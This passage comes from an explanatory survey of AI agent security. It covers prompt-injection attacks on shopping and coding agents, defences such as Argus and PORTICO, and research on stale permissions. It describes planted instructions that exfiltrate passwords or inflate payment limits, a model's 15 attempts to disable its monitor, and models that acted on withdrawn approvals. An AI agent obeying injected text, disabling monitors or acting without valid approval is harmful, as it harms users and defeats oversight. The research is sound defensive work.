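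A merchant then supplies terms saying that the checkout may need authority to spend up to $80 and that the payee will be known later. The shopping agent turns these terms into a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee. The checking sub-agent accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no objection. The user sees the higher ceiling described as headroom and signs. The merchant charges $80, and every signature is valid.

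This attack needs a weakened rule, a dishonest merchant and a user who accepts the explanation. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2. The demonstration still shows why using a second agent as a checker may add little protection, since the checker's evidence came from the party it was supposed to guard against. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar weakness when one CaMeL agent passed planted text to another as if it were the user's request.

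Aviv and colleagues propose moving the comparison into fixed code. A merchant could state a price but could not justify a higher maximum, and the approval screen would show the exact maximum and warn if the payee was unrestricted. AP2 doesn't yet cover transferring a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so it has no standard way to show a later agent that the purpose came from the user.

### Taking intent only from the user's words

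If hostile text can corrupt anything the agent writes, a system can refuse to use the agent's words as evidence. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar et al., 2026) describes a system called Argus that does this. Argus runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request a program makes to change a file or open a network connection.

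Argus captures the user's typed text directly from the keyboard, the command line or another approved channel. A language model given only this text lists the files and internet addresses the user named and what the user wants done with them. Ordinary code then removes any target that does not appear word for word in the request. It also removes any permission to change or delete a file if the user's words do not support that permission. A later message from the user can add permissions, but a web page, tool result or statement by the agent can't.

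Argus ignores the rest of the conversation because models repeat what they read. Suppose a web page tells an agent to upload a file to an address, and the agent then writes that it will use that address. If Argus treated the conversation as evidence of intent, the agent's sentence would seem to authorise the upload. Kashyap and colleagues write that this "would let an injection approve its own action".

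In the Argus example, a user asks an agent to fix a failing test in a project folder, but a file contains a planted instruction to send a cloud password to an outside address. The agent is allowed to edit the project. When one of its programs reads the password file, Argus marks that program and any other program that receives the data. When a marked program tries to open an outgoing connection, Argus holds the connection, finds nothing in the user's request to justify it, and stops only that program, so the agent can continue the repair.

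Users rarely name everything a task needs, so Argus allows routine work inside the project folder and connections to a few approved sites. It sends other risky operations to a second language model, which judges them against the user's request. Kashyap and colleagues tested the system on 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks, and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of five runs.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
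|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The improvement for GPT-5.1 is slightly overstated, because its rate with Argus includes 15 failed attempts to disable the monitor, while its rate without Argus excludes such attempts. Without them, the rate with Argus is about 44%. Task completion fell by less than one percentage point on average, because the agents could recover after a block.

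Most of the attacks that still succeeded looked like ordinary work, such as fetching a page or running a search. Argus also doesn't guarantee protection against harm done entirely through permitted operations, such as writing false content in a file the user asked the agent to edit. A similar defence for shopping agents would have trouble with Selection Whisper, since both pairs of shoes match the user's stated request. Argus can't yet trace a task across several separate agents.

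Relying on the user's words causes problems when the task depends on instructions from elsewhere. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a service that tells the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignored every instruction in a tool result could not finish the task. Argus doesn't ignore all such instructions, but many of its false alarms with GLM-5.2 came from web tasks in which the agent had to find addresses the user had not named.

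### Catching a wrong value

A correct purpose with a wrong value is easier to handle if the system can work out the right value from the request. IntentFlow, the system by Ameur and colleagues that translates "my manager" into an address, compares each important value with what the user authorised, without requiring a reason from the agent.

In a live test with GPT-4o mini, the agent proposed a corrupted call in 17 of 110 attacked tasks. IntentFlow blocked all 17 and let 48 of 50 harmless tasks through. In 16 of the 17 cases, the attacker put the instruction in one document and the value in another. With so few corrupted calls, the 95% confidence interval for the blocking rate runs from 82% to 100%. The test also gave IntentFlow the correct intent, identified the hostile documents for it, and assumed that users always answered confirmation requests correctly.

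In the earlier comparison, 37.0% of 200 prepared attacks succeeded when the system checked only whether a recipient, participant, file path or internet address matched the user's intent. More succeeded when the system checked only where values came from, and fewer succeeded against the full system, which also checks database queries. The result supports checks against a correct record of what the user wants, but it does not show that the agent's own account of its purpose helps.

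### A test of whether intent claims add security

Argus and IntentFlow don't use the agent's stated reason, and AIAM-1, which requires one, has no benchmark results. A direct test would run the same attacks against agents with the same narrow permissions and vary only the information about purpose given to the policy engine: none, an intent derived from the user's words, the agent's own claim, or both the derived intent and the claim.

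The test also needs a control like Rastogi's irrelevant sentence. In some runs, the researchers would replace the agent's claim with one copied from an honest run of the same task. If the policy engine did just as well with the copy, the agent's claim about this particular action was not helping it. The attacker would have to know the format of the claims and be allowed to plant text that shapes them. The researchers should also tune each version to block the same share of harmless work, since a policy engine can stop more attacks by refusing more often.

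To measure how much the agent's claim helps, researchers should count the attacks that pass both the authority check and the comparison with the user's words but fail because of the claim. They should count false reasons, planted facts, wrong values and forged purposes separately. The claim is most likely to help against false reasons, if attackers find it hard to control the agent's explanation as well as its action. It should help least against planted facts, because the agent's honest explanation would support the wrong purchase.

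The experiment should include mistakes that involve no attacker, such as the cooking assistant that adds a skillet to the order. An agent that has drifted from its task on its own has no planted cover story to repeat, so its stated reason may expose the error. If stated reasons exposed only mistakes of this kind, a firm could still stop an action because the reason given was strange, but it should not let a good reason replace an approval the action would otherwise need.

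## How long should an agent's permissions last?

In the bookkeeping case, the user's approval from Monday still worked on Friday. An expiry date might have prevented this, but designers also have to work out which events should end a permission, what happens to other permissions that depend on it, and how often people will tolerate being asked for the same approval.

### How permissions pile up

Many agents start each task afresh, but others carry records from one session to the next, including credentials, permissions and rules about when to act. An old record can authorise such an agent's next action, so a clean prompt doesn't make the agent safe. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of these agents, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works and found that researchers had paid more attention to how agents accumulate and retrieve records than to how agents give them up.

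Saved approvals are the most visible kind of lasting permission. A user who tires of permission requests chooses "always allow", and the software saves a rule that automatically approves later requests. An agent may also keep using a stored credential long after the user expected it to expire. This could happen with the four-month tokens that members of the OpenID Foundation found in production systems.

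Permissions can also accumulate in an agent's memory. Its notes may contain a password, or a statement that the user allows it to edit supplier records. Ordinary notes have no expiry date, and a summary of them may preserve a permission after someone deletes the original note.

Scheduled work adds to an agent's accumulated permissions because nobody is present to approve access when it runs. If a firm has its assistant check invoices at two every morning, the permission has to exist before the run starts and last as long as the schedule. If everyone forgets about the job, the permission may remain for years.

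### Too broad, too early or too long

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates three faults that a single count of excess permissions would combine. A permission is too broad if the task never needs it. It comes too early if the agent holds it before the step that needs it, and lasts too long if the agent still holds it after the last such step.

Their example is an agent that reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message. Each step needs one permission. At every step, they count the permissions that the agent holds but does not need just then, and add up the counts:

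excess exposure = Σ |A_t \ P_t|

A_t is the set of permissions the agent holds at step t, and P_t is the set that step t needs.

| When the system grants and removes permissions | Read | Configure | Send | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants all three at the start, removes none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Grants each when first needed, removes none | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Grants each for its own step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

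The agent can finish the job under all three policies. Granting permissions later cuts the total from 6 to 3 by removing only the excess from granting them too early. Under the first two policies, the agent keeps permission to read for two steps longer than it needs and permission to configure for one. Only revoking permissions removes this excess. If the agent's credential also allowed deletion, which no step needs, the total under the first policy would rise to 9.

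Yu and colleagues then replayed 12 workflows of four to seven steps, covering storage, communication and cloud operations. The table gives average exposure per workflow.

| Policy | Too broad | Too early | Too long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every permission in the field of work | 91.33 | 13 | 13 | 117.33 |
| All the task's permissions from the start | 0 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Each permission from first use onwards | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
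| Each permission for one step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Narrow credentials remove most of the excess here, but not the 13 units of stale permission. A firm could therefore follow all the advice about narrow scopes and still let old permissions accumulate.

We can learn little about real offices from the exact figures, because they follow from how Yu and colleagues built the workflows. Every step needs one new permission and never reuses an old one, so a workflow of T steps always leaves T(T − 1)/2 units of stale exposure. That is 3 for three steps and 21 for seven, and it would be 190 for twenty. Real jobs return to the same tools, which would lower the number. The one-step policy scored zero by relying on an answer key that listed what each step needed, so zero is a target for real products rather than a measurement of how one performs.

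In a small live test of leftover permissions, Yu and colleagues had Qwen2 7B, an old open model, read, draft, send and archive a message. After sending the message, the model received a planted instruction to send a second one to an outsider. It tried to do so in all 12 attacked runs. It succeeded in all nine runs under the three policies that kept the permission to send, and in none of the three under the one-step policy. The model finished the legitimate work every time. The test covered one model, one mail task and one planted instruction, and repeated runs took the same course, so it demonstrates the risk but doesn't give a general rate.

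### What coding agents save after an approval

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, read the source code of eight coding agents to find out what each one saves when a user approves an action. Four save a rule that can permit later actions in new sessions. The researchers gave these four a history of ordinary command-line tasks and measured how many later actions would run without an approval prompt, counting only those that would have triggered one in a fresh installation.

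| Agent | What it saves | What the rule permits later | Formerly gated actions that run unasked after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | The tool's name | Any shell command, after approval of one | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The name of the command | Any use of that command, whatever the file | 84% |
| Codex | The opening words of the command | Any command that opens the same way, in any project | 12% |
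| OpenCode | The exact command | The same command in the same project | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after one task, because one approval of its shell tool covers everything the shell can do. Gemini CLI went from 12% after one task to 44% after two. When a user approves a command that changes one file's access settings, Gemini CLI saves only the command's name, so the agent can later change any file's access settings without asking.

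The other four agents retain less. Cline and Continue rely on settings, OpenHands keeps an approval only within one conversation, and Aider saves refusals.

Codex and OpenCode ran almost the same amount without asking the user, even though OpenCode's rule is stricter as written. That amount also depends on how closely later work resembles earlier work, so a buyer can't judge an agent from the wording of its rules alone. The figures apply only to people who choose the lasting option, because approving an action once doesn't create a rule.

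### The permissions changed and the model did not

Zhang and colleagues next asked whether ordinary use makes planted instructions more dangerous. They ran 508 attack cases from AgentDojo on six models, first with no saved approvals and then after up to 64 harmless tasks. They chose those tasks without regard to what the later attack would need. An attack succeeds only if the model attempts the harmful action, the action runs unasked, and the action then achieves the attacker's goal:

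P(success) = P(attempt) × P(runs unasked, if attempted) × P(achieves the goal, if it runs)

For GPT-4.1 after 64 tasks, the attack success rate is 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687, or about 0.28. With no saved approvals, the second factor was zero, so no attack succeeded.

The model's attempt rate rose only from 0.368 to 0.408, and at the original rate the product would still have been about 0.25. Nearly all the added danger came from rules that the agent software stores outside the model. The effect was clearer for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose attempt rate fell from 0.903 to 0.476 over the same history while successful attacks rose from zero to 35.1%.

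Overly broad permissions are harder to notice when the model resists attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted the harmful action in one of 508 cases at every stage, and no attack succeeded against it, although by the end its saved permissions would have allowed almost anything. But these attacks were fixed, and the results for Gray Swan's stronger attacker suggest that this kind of protection can weaken quickly.

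The starting point of zero overstates how much protection approval requests give. In the test, software blocked every action that needed approval, as if the user always refused. Real users get approval fatigue and would approve some of those actions, so removing the requests does less harm than the figures suggest.

### Tying an approval more closely to its purpose

Under a more precise rule, an old approval covers fewer later actions. Zhang and colleagues kept the 64-task history fixed and changed only what a saved approval covered. The table shows attack success for the four models that the attacks affected.

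| What an old approval covers | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same operation on anything | 27.9% | 35.1% | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| The same operation within a group, such as one e-mail domain | 8.8% | 11.6% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| The same operation on the same resource | 2.9% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| Nothing beyond Progent's policy for the current task | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
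| Nothing beyond the exact actions the current task needs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Naming the exact resource in an approval removes most of the risk, but the approval can still be misused on that resource. In the bookkeeping case, if Monday's approval covered edits to one named supplier's record and Friday's planted line concerns the same supplier, the old approval still applies, because the rule records the operation and the record but not why the user approved the edit.

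Tying approval to the current task closes this gap, but the test's design guaranteed the zeros in the last row. The attacker's action in these cases always lies outside the user's task, and Zhang and colleagues supplied the list of actions that each task needs. The test doesn't show whether software could draw up that list, which was the hard part for intent certificates.

Even an action that exactly matches an earlier approval can be unsafe if something it depends on has changed. Zhang and colleagues tested Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose on 55 command-line cases in which the approved action stayed the same but its surroundings, such as the contents of a script, changed. Saved approvals raised the attack success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average, with the largest increase for Goose and the smallest for Codex. In the two cases where only a file's contents had changed, the increase was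 30 points even for Codex, though two cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

### Gemini CLI, Codex and Muse

Zhang and colleagues connect their findings to three product flaws, and the connection is stronger for some than for others. They write that saved tool permissions in Gemini CLI stayed in force from one workspace to another, which helped make it possible for an outsider to run programs on the user's machine (remote code execution). The advisory's title also mentions a bypass of workspace trust, the setting that marks a folder as safe, so the saved permissions were only part of the cause.

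Zhang and colleagues also interpret a Codex advisory as a case of old approvals taking effect in a repository that an attacker controls, but the advisory's title refers to malicious MCP configuration files, which points to a different fault. Their own examination of Codex is better evidence. When a user grants a lasting approval, Codex saves the command's opening words to a file shared by all projects, without recording the project, task or reason. A matching command in another project then ran without a new approval request, in a mode that let it write where Codex's sandbox would have blocked it. They tested these stages separately and did not carry out a complete attack. They reported the issue to the vendor before publication.

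Muse is a personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), it runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud and is meant to work more proactively and for longer than a chatbot. On 21 September the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in its Mac app. Malware already running under the user's account could capture the token that controlled the agent without special permission from the operating system, as Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*. Wardle showed that a hijacked session could locate a linked iPhone and start a Bluetooth scan on it. Meta fixed the app within a day.

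*Meta Muse Flaw Exposed Mac Users* (Gonzales, 2026) describes the danger as abuse of permissions that users had already granted. Zhang and colleagues count it as residual authority, but the term doesn't fit well, because the product was 13 days old and most users presumably still wanted the permissions they had just given it. The flaw was serious because one token gave access to so many permissions. If access to a phone's location had ended with each request, a thief would have had less to use, though malware that stayed on the machine could have waited for the next request.

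### Ending a permission when the work is done

A clock is a crude way to end a permission, since a task may take two minutes or two days. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, instead ends it when a particular piece of work finishes. The system, PORTICO, stands between a coding agent and its tools and follows a contract that someone has written for the task. In the main example, the agent has to add a time limit to one program file and carry the change into a second:

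1. At the start, the agent can edit the first file and its test file, and run the tests.
2. The agent tries to read some packaging notes. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. The agent asks for the second file. The contract makes that file available on request, so PORTICO issues temporary handles for reading and editing it.
4. The agent makes the change and the tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles.
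5. The agent later tries an old handle again, and PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

Each handle is a capability in Hardy's sense, with a limited life. After it expires, the model may still have the file's name, but the name gives it no access. PORTICO counts a subtask as finished based on the result of a test that it ran itself, a signal from the software that manages the workflow, or a person's decision, and it ignores the model's own report that the subtask is complete.

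Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both finished the work in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to use the temporary permission again, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. The design guarantees this outcome, so the test mainly confirms that the software works and that cancelling a permission doesn't have to interfere with the job.

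PORTICO interfered more in wider tests. On one set of tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permissions. They completed only about a fifth with just the starting permissions and no way to ask for more, so most of the runs completed with PORTICO depended on being able to request access. About 8% of runs with the fixed list strayed outside the task's permitted scope, but none did with PORTICO.

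Those 19 lost runs had several causes, including grants that were too narrow. A supplementary set of runs better isolates the effect of cancellation on success. Agents succeeded in 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and in all 42 when the same permissions stayed open. Some contracts closed access too early or offered no way to reopen it, and some agents didn't ask for it again. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write.

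### Checking the approval when the change happens

An owner may withdraw an approval after the agent has read it but before the agent acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the service checks the approval and makes the change in a single indivisible operation, so the approval cannot be withdrawn between the two.

The paper supports the proposal with 17 published security advisories for three agent products: 13 for OpenClaw and two each for Cursor and Claude Code. The flaws have since been fixed. In five cases, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. For example, a product ran a script that somebody had rewritten after the user approved it. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product did. For example, a user approved the command shown on the screen, and the product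 ran it with arguments that the screen had left out.

These proportions are evidence against expiry dates as a general remedy. No time limit would have helped in the 12 cases, and one would have helped in the other five only if it had expired before the change. The evidence is limited because most of the cases concern one product and Santos-Grueiro did the sorting, but it suggests that what an approval covers matters at least as much as how long it lasts.

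Commit-time authorisation therefore requires one complete justification for the exact change. The approval must still be in force and match the change in every detail. The facts the approval relied on must still be true, any earlier steps the change depends on must be complete, and the branch of work the change belongs to must not have been cancelled.

A single justification has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose an owner gives approval 3 when a support ticket is at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for that version and then withdraws it. If a system checked separately for an approval that is still in force and an approval that names the current version, it would find approval 3 and approval 4, even though no approval in force covers version 8.

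Santos-Grueiro tested whether models could do this checking themselves. Five models were given 18 tasks and told to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, an owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change when no outside check could block it.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
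|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice, so they understood the rule. Only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly looked for changes when it had the means. Without a signal, even a model with good judgement could act on a withdrawn approval, because it often had no way to learn that the owner had withdrawn it. The counts for Fable leave out runs that its provider's misuse filter refused.

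Common agent software doesn't check that an approval is still valid before acting on it. LangChain's approval feature pauses for a person's decision, then runs the tool without rechecking the approval or the record it concerns. In 23 runs where an owner changed something during the pause, LangChain applied all 28 pending changes without authority. With the commit-time check added, the system refused all 28. The check typically adds less than a millisecond, but the service that makes the change has to support it, so a firm can add it more easily to its own database than to a bank's.

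A strict check can also refuse changes that people want. Santos-Grueiro's policy tied each approval to the version of the whole record, so even an edit to a field that the agent had never read cancelled the approval. This caused four refusals for Qwen and three for each of the other models. In another test, every model sent two approved changes to the same record together. The first change produced a new version, which invalidated the approval for the second. The system therefore refused the second change in all five cases, although a person who had approved both would probably have wanted both.

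### What a system must remember after a revocation

When somebody withdraws a permission, the system has to work out which other permissions depended on it. DelegateGuard withdraws every grant that descends from a cancelled one, so it needs a record of which grant each one came from. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show in *ResidualAuth* that a list of current permissions is not enough to trace these dependencies.

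In one example, an organisation lets a manager agent export data, and the manager passes the permission to a second agent. In another version, the organisation has also given the second agent the same permission directly. If the organisation then withdraws the manager's permission, the second agent must lose access in the first version but keep it in the second. The list of current permissions doesn't show which version applies, because it is identical in both before the withdrawal.

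Choi and colleagues prove that a current list of who can reach whom through grants can leave out information needed for later decisions. With N agents under one organisation and a single permission, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different histories can produce the same list and still require different decisions later. For ten agents the exponent is 45, so the missing information amounts to at least 45 yes-or-no facts. An ordinary database can easily store that, but problems arise when a system keeps only a summary or relies on the model's own notes.

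In a test of the notes, two open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, kept a running record of permissions as grants, withdrawals and expiries arrived in batches, then had to say whether an action was allowed. The questions came in pairs with opposite answers, and a model scored only if it got both right. Working from their own notes, Qwen answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly and Gemma 61. Given an exact record of the grants, Qwen answered 94 and Gemma 88. The exact record always fitted within the limit on the notes, so lack of space did not cause the errors. Some notes were wrong, and in other cases the model answered wrongly even though its notes contained what it needed.

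A stronger model can't recover information that a summary leaves out. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs from the full history but none from a short extract, because both halves of each pair had the same extract.

Choi and colleagues also compared advice with enforcement, in separate sets of 128 runs. When the permission system only advised Qwen, the model proposed eight unauthorised actions and all eight took effect. When the system controlled the tools, Qwen again proposed eight, but none took effect. Enforcement blocked the actions without improving the model's judgement. An agent's memory can reasonably include that a permission once existed, but the system should check a separate record to determine whether it still does.

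### The cost of asking again

The safest rule in Zhang and colleagues' tests was to carry no permissions forward, so the agent has to ask again in every task. This is inconvenient, and it can also weaken security. Claude Code's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the requests mounted up, so each unnecessary request makes people less likely to refuse a dangerous one later. A firm that made all its permissions expire every hour might end up with less effective supervision than before.

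Renewal doesn't always need a person. PORTICO can reopen access when a trusted event, such as a new phase of work, shows that the agent needs it again. The firm can give a scheduled job a narrow permission with an end date and hold anything unusual until somebody is available. It also makes sense for permissions to last longer when the stakes are lower. An agent that runs the same tests fifty times a day can keep that permission for the whole project. Asking a person about every new supplier account number takes little time because suppliers rarely change banks, and it can prevent a payment to the wrong account, which is hard to recover.

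Other conditions may be more useful than a time limit. An approval could depend on the task, the project, the recipient, the exact values or the contents of the files involved. Each added condition stops some unwanted actions but also causes some needless requests for approval. Zhang and colleagues leave finding the smallest sufficient set of conditions as an open problem.

Records of real work could settle much of it. Researchers would follow volunteers for several months and note each occasion on which an old approval matched a new action, along with everything that had changed in between. They would then ask the person who gave the approval whether it was meant to cover that action. With those answers, they could replay the same months under different rules and calculate two rates for each:

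missed = unwanted actions that would run unasked ÷ all unwanted actions

needless = wanted actions that would trigger a question ÷ all wanted actions

Ordinary work contains few attacks, so a separate test would need an attacker who knows which conditions the rule checks and changes something else.

If checks on recipients and file contents caught nearly every unwanted action, approvals could safely last for months and the agent would seldom have to ask. If people often rejected actions even though the recipients and file contents were unchanged, the checks would also need to cover the purpose of the task, and approvals should end when the task does. The same comparison would test whether elapsed time predicts rejections. It might predict very little, in which case expiry dates would be useful mainly for removing forgotten permissions.
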